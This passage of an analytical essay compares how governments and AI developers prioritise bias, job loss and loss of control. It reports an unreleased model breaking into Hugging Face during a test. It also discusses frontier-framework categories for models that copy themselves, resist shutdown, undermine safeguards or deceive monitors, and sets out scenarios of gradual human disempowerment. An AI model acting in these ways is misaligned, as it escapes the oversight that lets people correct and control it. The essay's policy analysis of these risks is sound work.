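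Scores can change abruptly when officials learn more. The 2025 register put the failure of water infrastructure at the lowest impact level, but the 2026 edition puts it at the highest because further analysis found much worse effects on essential services. If officials can misjudge a system that engineers understand well by that much, their first scores for advanced AI would deserve little confidence.

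The register doesn't give AI a score of its own. It covers "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. AI is a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. AI can still affect the scores indirectly, because officials must consider how chronic risks make acute events worse, such as when AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper.

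The UK Government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The report describes 26 risks but does not score their likelihood or impact, because officials consider such scores less useful for systemic, enduring problems. Its entry on AI covers biased decisions, job displacement and criminal misuse, and links AI to the design of biological weapons. The entry has no scenario for loss of control.

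An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk. Loss-of-control scenarios belong to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### A biased hiring system under two methods

HUDERIA and the UK register can produce very different results for the same system. In an invented example, 5,000 employers screen applicants with the same software. In a year, they receive 200,000 applications from qualified people over 50. The software wrongly rejects 15 per cent of these, but only 5 per cent of applications from equally qualified younger people. It therefore wrongly rejects 30,000 applications from the older group, 20,000 more than it would at the younger group's rate.

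A team using HUDERIA could rate the harm to older applicants as follows:

- Gravity: serious, because they lose the chance of a job and some may never find a comparable one.
- Scope: high, with 30,000 wrongful rejections a year, concentrated in one group.
- Reversibility: partial. The developer can correct the software and employers can pay compensation, but someone else now has the job.
- Probability: certain, because it is already happening.

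The team would also look for cumulative effects. Each employer accounts for an average of only six of the 30,000 rejections, so assessing one employer alone would make the scope look tiny. Shared software also makes the harm more serious for each person. If three employers each made independent mistakes 15 per cent of the time, the chance that all three would reject a qualified older applicant would be 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about one in 300. If all three use the same software and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 15 per cent. HUDERIA covers this possibility by having teams consider how a system might combine with others that serve a similar purpose.

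The system would very probably count as a significant risk. The team should then consult older applicants, assess the harm in full and either correct the software or stop using it. The zero questions complicate this, because human recruiters may discriminate too. If recruiters would wrongly reject 20 per cent of older applicants, the software does less harm than the process it replaced, although it still discriminates.

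The same system would score low on the UK register's scale. It causes no direct deaths. If each of the 20,000 additional rejections costs someone £5,000 in pay, the total is £100 million, just enough for a "moderate" economic score. But other applicants got those jobs and earned that pay, so the loss to the national economy could be close to zero. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials record information about unequal effects on vulnerable groups in words, alongside the seven impact scores.

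In practice, officials wouldn't score the hiring system, because it doesn't cause an emergency. It would fall under the chronic risk of AI, where bias has no score. HUDERIA makes the system a priority and the register leaves it out because HUDERIA is meant to protect rights and the register to prepare for disasters. Neither result is a mistake, but quoting either one as the official view of how serious biased hiring is would mislead people.

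The EU already lists hiring software as high-risk, so nobody there needs to work out how severe the harm is. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* confirms that Canada's directive covers decisions to hire people into the public service. The directive doesn't apply to private employers, so it wouldn't cover most of the 5,000.

### Where mass job loss and loss of control would fall

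| Instrument | Biased hiring | Mass job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Covered from December 2027 | Covers AI that helps to manage or dismiss workers, but not AI that replaces them | Not on the list |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if a developer identifies it as systemic | Only if a developer identifies it as systemic | Mandatory |
| HUDERIA | Covered | Possible, as a cumulative effect | Possible, as a threat to the right to life |
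| Canada's assessment | Federal hiring only | No separate category | No separate category |
| UK risk assessments | Chronic risk without a score | Chronic risk without a score | Separate AI risk register |

Mass job loss has the weakest legal coverage. The AI Act classifies software that selects which clerks to dismiss as high-risk, but it doesn't classify software as high-risk for replacing all the clerks, although that may put far more people out of work. The Act regulates how a system treats individuals, and an employer may treat each worker correctly while lawfully making them all redundant.

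In Britain, the speed of the job losses would matter more than their size. If a million people each lost £35,000 in pay, the total would be £35 billion, enough for the highest economic score in the register. A sudden shock of this kind might count as an acute risk, but the same losses spread over ten years would be a chronic risk and get no score.

Officials would find it difficult to place loss of control in the register even if they wanted to include it. The Delphi panel's 9 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe, taken at face value, would put it in the same cell as a pandemic, which is scored as catastrophic with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. The much lower estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament would put an AI catastrophe in one of the two lowest likelihood bands. Officials might also exclude extinction before scoring it, because a reasonable worst case leaves out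 highly unlikely extremes.

The Code of Practice and HUDERIA come closest to covering all three harms with one procedure. A developer could use the Code's process for discrimination, job loss and loss of control, but is required to use it only for loss of control. HUDERIA could in principle treat all three as threats to human rights, but it assesses one system at a time, so like the UN test it doesn't rank harms across society. Each of the other instruments excludes at least one of the harms or refers it elsewhere.

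### Why governments keep the harms apart

One good reason for separate procedures is that different people can prevent each harm. An employer can stop using a biased hiring tool but can't make a frontier model safe. The model's developer may be able to make it safe but can't run a national retraining programme. Employers and developers can learn what to do from a list of their duties, but not from a single ranking of harms.

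The evidence for each harm also differs. An auditor can measure a hiring tool's error rates, and a developer can test whether a model resists being switched off. Estimating future job losses requires assumptions about wages, new occupations and how quickly companies adopt the technology. A procedure general enough to suit all three would give little guidance on any of them. HUDERIA, for example, covers almost any harm to human rights but leaves each team to decide how to combine the criteria.

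Discrimination is often unlawful, so a regulator can order a company to stop it without showing that it is worse than some other harm. Replacing workers is usually lawful, and many governments want the higher productivity it may bring. A regulator therefore has a clear mandate to act on discrimination but not on job losses, even when the job losses hurt more people.

These reasons justify different procedures for managing the harms, but governments still have to compare them. A finance ministry, for example, has to divide its budget between inspecting employers, retraining workers and testing advanced models. The existing instruments would give it a list of duties for inspecting employers, a description without scores for retraining workers and a separate register for testing models. It could compare the three only by adding its own estimates of how much harm each programme would prevent.

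## How do AI companies decide which harms come first?

AI companies choose between harms before any regulator does, because they decide which dangers can delay or stop a new model. Twelve developers have published procedures for handling catastrophic risks, mostly weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's rule for which risks to include is one of the clearest. Under that rule, work on a model can be halted over the risk of a cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage, but not over the risk of gradual job losses worth the same amount.

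### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, covers only "severe harm". By this OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The framework sorts capabilities, meaning things a model can do. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

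- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same skills, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

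OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes all five tests, and it doesn't score or rank the risks that pass. It tracks three capabilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. It also studies five "research categories" because they might cause or contribute to severe harm, though they don't yet pass the tests.

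Once OpenAI tracks a capability, it tests new models for it against two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

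These rules slowed OpenAI's model development in August 2026. The company had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and introduced monitoring that uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

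OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company was still using the three tracked categories on 17 November, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its newest models.

### The three harms under the five tests

OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of bias or job loss under the five tests, but its definitions make it possible to attempt one. The job-loss column uses an invented case in which AI displaces 3 million workers over ten years and each loses $100,000 in pay, a total of $300 billion.

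| Test | Bias in automated decisions | Gradual job loss | Loss of control that ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, though seldom on this scale | Yes | Yes, in OpenAI's view, through self-improvement |
| Measurable | Partly: auditors can count a system's errors, but these depend on how people use it | Partly: tests show which tasks a model can do, not whom employers will dismiss | Self-improvement yes, some other routes not yet |
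| Severe | Rarely for one system, possibly for many together | Yes: $300 billion | Yes |
| Net new | **No**: older tools already cause it | Probably, at this scale and cost | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually builds up slowly, and only some of it is beyond remedy | **No**: builds up over years, and governments can soften it | Yes |
| Result | Excluded | Excluded | Tracked only in part |

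The net-new test excludes bias most clearly. The American health-care algorithm and the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles caused harm using tools from before 2021, and human officials discriminated long before that. Even if advanced AI makes bias new by spreading it further than older software could, the bias would still have to pass the severity test. In the earlier example of biased hiring software shared by 5,000 employers, rejected applicants lost about £100 million in pay, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's threshold.

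A biased medical system is more likely to be severe. One expert in the Delphi study suggested that a flawed kidney formula might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. At the upper end, the total would reach thousands within about a decade. However, the formula didn't need advanced AI, and the deaths would accumulate too slowly to count as instantaneous.

Job loss meets more of the criteria. The $300 billion in lost pay passes the severity test, and employers could hardly have replaced so many people at a similar cost with 2021 software. But spread evenly over ten years, the losses come to 25,000 workers a month, not far above the 20,992 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in November 2026. No single month would look like a disaster, so the harm isn't instantaneous. It isn't irremediable either, if that means no feasible policy could remedy it, because governments can pay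 benefits and fund retraining.

Both conclusions depend on what counts as the outcome. A dismissed worker feels the loss at once, and many long-serving workers never regain their earlier pay. If OpenAI applied the test to each worker, mass job loss might pass it. But the definition refers to "severe harms", and severity depends on the total harm, so it makes more sense to apply the test to society as a whole. A wave of dismissals that cost hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks might then qualify, while the same loss spread over ten years would not.

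Extinction easily meets the criteria of severity and irreversibility, but OpenAI tracks only one of the main routes to it. It tracks self-improvement because this could speed up AI research so much that people can't keep up with the new risks or maintain control. A model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown is only a research category, as is its ability to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI considers its account of how self-copying would lead to severe harm too immature for tracking. It also moved nuclear weapons to the research list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, so even an extremely severe risk can go untracked because the company can't measure it.

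The tests also give probability very little weight, since a risk only has to be plausible. If the $300 billion job loss had a 50 per cent chance of happening and a cyberattack that would do the same damage in a day had a 1 per cent chance, that difference would count for very little.

- Job loss: 0.5 × $300 billion = $150 billion in expected losses
- Cyberattack: 0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion in expected losses

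OpenAI would track the cyberattack, although the expected losses from unemployment are 50 times larger. This may be reasonable, because a company has to prepare for a sudden or irreversible harm in advance, whereas a slow one leaves time to learn and change course. The list is best read as a list of what a developer must prepare for before release, and it is a poor guide to which harms are largest.

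### What happened to persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the framework. In the change log for the second, OpenAI wrote that it would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, without saying which criterion it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In the same passage, it listed preventing bias in its products among the subjects it studies outside the framework.

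Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, after the change, OpenAI would no longer assess models for this risk before release. Experts disagreed about the decision. Among the critics, Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and those living in authoritarian states. Her point about children is relevant to the severity test, which depends on totals and can miss a grave harm to a small group.

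An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous found the change reasonable. The researcher said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon. The point about testing is strong, because a laboratory can check whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, but the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it, who sees it and what else those people believe.

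The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the first version had also covered a much more extreme danger. Its Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He accepted that society had to deal with ordinary persuasion but doubted that any social response could cope with such a model. He thought the purpose of a framework like this was to track risks long before they became problems.

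He is right that the extreme version deserves separate treatment. The ability to persuade almost anyone would be new, and its effects could be severe and very hard to reverse. If OpenAI couldn't measure it, it clearly belonged on the research list, alongside nuclear weapons. Even if persuasion is a problem for society that OpenAI can't solve alone, that is no reason for the company to stop testing for it.

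### What legal requirements added

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of the EU Code of Practice and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation includes election interference and other organised attempts to sway public opinion. It is back on a list of catastrophic or systemic risks a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

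The rules obliged OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk but didn't provide a way to measure it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and has defined three tiers of capability for them. It has defined no tiers for manipulation and says its method for estimating that risk is still at an early stage. The company still thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may be a better response than testing beforehand.

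Loss of control also covers more than it does in the Preparedness Framework. It includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The three tiers describe how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people who monitor it. OpenAI also regards these tiers as exploratory, except for self-improvement.

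The threshold for harm is far lower. The governance framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Each threshold implies a rough exchange rate between money and lives:

- Preparedness Framework: $200 billion ÷ 2,000 people = $100 million per person killed or gravely injured, taking "hundreds of billions" and "thousands" at their lowest
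- Frontier Governance Framework: $1 billion ÷ 50 deaths = $20 million per death

American transport officials value a death at $14.2 million. By that figure, the Preparedness Framework's threshold for financial losses is about seven times too high relative to its threshold for deaths. The grid in the Delphi study set its financial threshold too low relative to deaths.

Even the lower threshold doesn't cover job loss. The job losses in the example amount to 300 times the $1 billion limit, but they result from thousands of separate decisions by employers rather than a single incident. Bias isn't among the four categories either. A company that followed both of OpenAI's frameworks perfectly could release a model without estimating how many people it would put out of work.

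### Anthropic's two tracks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also separates catastrophic risks from the rest, but it has published a general method for the rest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks and requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes a broader framework for dangers that range from biological threats to fraud and child safety. It has five dimensions:

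- Physical: effects on bodily health.
- Psychological: effects on mental health and thinking.
- Economic: financial consequences and effects on property.
- Societal: effects on communities, institutions and shared systems.
- Individual autonomy: effects on personal decisions and freedoms.

For each dimension, staff consider how likely and how large the harm is, whom it affects and how long it lasts. They also ask what caused it, how much the technology contributed and whether anyone can feasibly reduce it. These factors cover several criteria that OpenAI's tests leave out, including distribution and tractability. Bias could count as an economic, societal or autonomy harm, and nothing excludes it for being old or slow.

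Anthropic's framework is meant for examining a product. It gives no weights, scores or minimum severity, so nobody outside the company can work out whether a given case of bias would come before a given risk of fraud. By contrast, people can use OpenAI's tests to predict what that company will leave out, even if they disagree with the result.

One of Anthropic's examples is "computer use", a feature that lets a model operate software on a person's behalf. Staff considered how automating banking software could help fraudsters, and how automating messaging tools could help people run scams or influence campaigns. They then set stricter thresholds for acting against misuse. In another case, they weighed the harm of dangerous answers against the drawbacks of refusing harmless requests, and reduced unnecessary refusals by 45 per cent in one model.

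Anthropic's remedies suit misuse better than job loss. The company can change a model's behaviour, detect suspicious activity or block an account. But an employer that lawfully replaces its clerks with Claude is using the product as intended, so Anthropic has no misuse to detect or block. The economic dimension of Anthropic's approach could include the clerks' lost wages, but the company's examples under this approach concern fraud and other misuse.

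Anthropic's proposals to governments address job loss and catastrophe separately. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, would require the largest developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, from October 2025, sets out possible responses to different amounts of disruption, from grants for training workers to national funds that would own shares in AI. Matching the response to the size of the job losses is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but governments would have to carry out and pay for most of these measures.

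### How other companies set priorities

Few developers explain their choice of risks even as fully as OpenAI does. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They scored the frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 per cent and the median was 18 per cent.

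Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most don't say why they chose those and left out others. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for inclusion, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet them. Cohere, which makes AI for businesses, says it leaves out self-copying and other autonomous behaviour because it considers the research on these dangers too immature. OpenAI responded to similar uncertainty by creating its list of risks to research.

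Companies scored between 0 and 75 per cent on whether they give priority to the most severe and probable risks. Cohere came last overall but scored highest here because it describes a clear process and rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability". But no company publishes probability or severity scores for the scenarios it worries about, or states the largest combination of the two that it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company's priorities match its estimates.

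The companies are also poor at looking for risks they haven't already listed. Nine scored zero for identifying unknown risks, and the others scored no more than 10 per cent. In its first framework, OpenAI committed a team to finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the second version.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with good internal practices and a vague document will score badly. The documents are also meant to manage catastrophic risks, so a company that omits bias from one may deal with it thoroughly elsewhere. The findings are better evidence that companies don't justify their priorities than that the priorities are wrong. Some of the documents have changed since they were scored. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a third version of its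 Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors don't.

### Should the filter be so narrow?

A rule that can halt a model's development has to be narrow enough to apply. If any serious harm could trigger it, staff would have to decide before each release whether future job losses outweighed medical benefits, and they would probably ignore the rule. A short list of harms lets them prepare tests and safeguards in advance and focus limited resources on the worst dangers, which matters when monitoring alone can take a fifth more computing power.

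Developers can also do more about some harms than others. OpenAI can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, and nobody else can do this as early or as cheaply. It can't set unemployment benefits or decide whom a bank lends to. Legal penalties give companies another reason to limit what they promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, so a company whose framework promised to prevent unemployment would risk a fine for something it couldn't control.

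Companies can misjudge even the risks they have tests for, which weakens the argument from measurability. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do, even though cyberattack was a tracked category with established tests. Insisting on measurable risks can also steer attention towards whatever already has a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to them.

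A more basic problem with slow and diffuse harms is that nobody is responsible for the total. The developer can say that employers decide whom to dismiss, and each employer can say that its cuts are lawful and small. EU law and Britain's risk assessments leave the same gap. The slow pace of these harms helps only if someone is monitoring them and has the power to respond.

OpenAI could meet this objection without halting every model that might eliminate jobs. A developer knows better than most employers or governments which tasks its models can do and how quickly customers are handing those tasks to them. It could publish that information with each release and name the level of displacement at which it would alert labour ministries. For bias, the developer should likewise report error rates for different groups, and the hospital or bank using the model should recheck them in its own setting.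 Neither duty would weaken the rules for catastrophic risks, but both would cost money and might reveal information that a company wants to keep from its competitors.

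## Do bias and job loss make an existential catastrophe more likely?

Some researchers believe that slow harms such as bias and job loss weaken society's ability to respond to them. If they are right, a company that prepares only for sudden catastrophes is wrong to assume that society will have time to deal with the slow ones. They conclude that bias, job loss and extinction shouldn't be ranked separately, because money spent on one might also reduce another. The argument is much weaker for bias than for job loss, where it is detailed enough to check step by step but still mostly theoretical.

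Two harms can be linked because one causes the other, as when mass unemployment leads to political collapse. They can also share a cause, as when the same careless engineering produces a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable model. Reducing bias therefore makes a catastrophe less likely only if bias helps to cause it or if the remedy also removes the shared cause.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

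*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive existential catastrophe happens in one abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

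Her main illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, and officials use AI systems for discriminatory profiling. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

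In this scenario, job loss and bias make people poorer, angrier and less trusting before the collapse, but neither triggers it. We can't tell from the scenario how much they matter, because it also includes engineered pathogens, mass surveillance and a world economy split into rival blocs, and the same cyberattack might have been just as deadly with full employment.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies were growing again by 2021. She also sees no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophes less plausible than decisive ones. That is a fair reason to study accumulative catastrophes, but it doesn't establish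 how likely either kind is.

Bias and job loss could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without being enough to cause one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but is not itself such a catastrophe. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to develop or use more dangerous weapons.

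Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped how existing AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely. An AI arms race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Misinformation on social media could lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic, and surveillance could help a repressive regime last indefinitely. They were most concerned about tension between states, which affects five of the six sources of existential risk on their map.

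No route on the map starts from biased decisions or job loss. The map isn't meant to be complete, so the omission is not evidence against a link to existential catastrophe. But the omission shows why the claim that present harms increase existential risk is too broad, since it could be true of misinformation and arms races but false of biased lending.

### How job loss could weaken human control

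The most developed argument about job loss is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Its scenario requires neither a sudden leap in AI nor a plot by AI systems. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work and cooperation. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

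In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Businesses therefore need people as both workers and customers. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles out this last point as great. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, culture no longer has to keep people productive, or even alive.

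For job loss to end in an existential catastrophe by this route, five things must be true. The first is that AI replaces nearly all human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at almost every kind of thinking, which would leave workers no other tasks to move to. American unemployment of 4 per cent shows that this hasn't happened, but it is weak evidence that it won't. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so the labour market could look healthy now whether or not AI goes on to replace nearly all human work.

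For job loss to lead to an existential catastrophe, people must also lose their influence. They might still have an income from shares or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but no longer decide much, and absolute disempowerment if AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy as a warning against relying on ownership, because the aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows absolute disempowerment as a flowchart that runs from capable AI, through its widespread use, to people who can't afford to survive. It places most opportunities for prevention late in the sequence, in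 how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's needs.

The third condition is that institutions have served people mainly because the institutions needed them. Countries that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Their governments don't depend on citizens' taxes and can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, predicts that governments funded by taxes on AI would also lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose rulers have spent heavily on citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained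 one, so a country's earlier institutions matter too. But all these states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show how a government would behave if it needed neither.

Fourth, a failure in one institution must spread to the others faster than they can correct it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People have an income again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes people more vulnerable to the state. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades, though governments eventually restricted smoking. These examples show that harm can spread between institutions, but not that it usually spreads faster than they can correct it.

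Finally, the loss must be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could lose the ability to reverse course while keeping all their formal authority. An organisation might still have the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system, but no longer have staff who could do the work without it. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed changeover procedures would make switching it off less disruptive. Hospitals and power companies could adopt these measures without waiting to find out whether the rest of the argument is right.

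Evidence about these steps is uneven, and the employment figures bear only on the first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how real conversations with AI can disempower individual users, such as by distorting their view of reality or leading them to act against their own values. It connects this to gradual disempowerment only conditionally. If teams of people and AI produce work that serves human values less well but still outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from what people want. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws.

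### Would people keep enough leverage?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the claim that people are safe as long as AI needs them. It treats humanity and AI as two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. AI needs people in the sense that it is fully productive only if they receive enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Without these, it produces only a fraction of its full output.

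Suppose people need 30 per cent of the resources to keep all this running. They need only 20 per cent to be as well off as before AI, because AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. An AI that cares nothing for people must still give them 30 per cent to reach full productivity, which leaves it with 70 per cent. Cooperation benefits it only if it would produce less than 70 per cent of its full output alone. In general, both sides can gain only if

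AI's output without people < 1 − the larger of the two shares

where output is a fraction of the maximum. How capable the AI is doesn't appear in the condition. What matters is how much it needs people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

People also have leverage if they can do damage. Suppose an AI needed nothing from people. With the same numbers, it would accept a deal that left them better off than before AI only if they could otherwise destroy more than 20 per cent of its output. Mohseni expects this leverage to fade too, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable system's output. Without either kind of leverage, people's welfare depends on how far the AI's goals include their interests (alignment).

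Mohseni assumes that human leverage will fade, and the model shows only what follows if it does. Economists disagree about whether it will. New kinds of work for people may keep appearing, and AI might then continue to depend on people. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that well-paid jobs could survive even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Smith allows for an exception if diverting energy from people to computing becomes profitable.

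Mohseni's result also suggests an objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, people could lose control only to other people. The danger would then be misalignment or a small group seizing power, and job loss would just be how it came about. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts out of human control. One company's AI maximises profit as instructed, a rival that keeps decisions with people loses business, and soon every company has to let AI decide. This argument is convincing about competition between companies but less so about governments, whose leaders would have equally capable and obedient AI to warn them and could act together to stop the drift.

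Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and for assuming that the public mostly looks on. Workers have fought back before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the jobs AI now threatens belong to skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ. Europe's welfare states could absorb job losses that would cause upheaval in the United States, and China's government could slow deployment by decree. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

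History supports only part of this. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-powered policing to make revolt even harder, and countries that hold back to lose out to competitors. But policing would protect only a government that had already escaped its citizens' control. It doesn't explain why citizens would fail to act earlier, while they could still vote and strike. Resistance could also be dangerous, since Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict.

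Another objection is that disempowerment might not be bad. Responding to *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum (Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy's decline is generally not considered bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and their descendants shared in the new wealth, whereas nothing guarantees people a share of an economy run by AI. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. But indifferent AI systems could still harm people if both compete for the same land and energy.

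### Does bias have the same causes as loss of control?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the replacement of people, so it gives no reason to think that biased decisions increase existential risk. Bias could still contribute by making people distrust the institutions that must respond to an emergency, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But scandals can also prompt reform. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, and the country's institutions kept working. To increase the risk this way, bias would have to destroy trust faster than such responses restore it, which Kasirzadeh assumes but doesn't show.

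Brauner and Chan made the more common claim, that bias and loss of control share causes, so fixing one helps to fix the other. One possible shared cause is a badly specified goal. The health-care algorithm's use of costs as a proxy for need resembles specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its formal objective but defeats its purpose. Grey and Segerie classify specification gaming as a form of misalignment.

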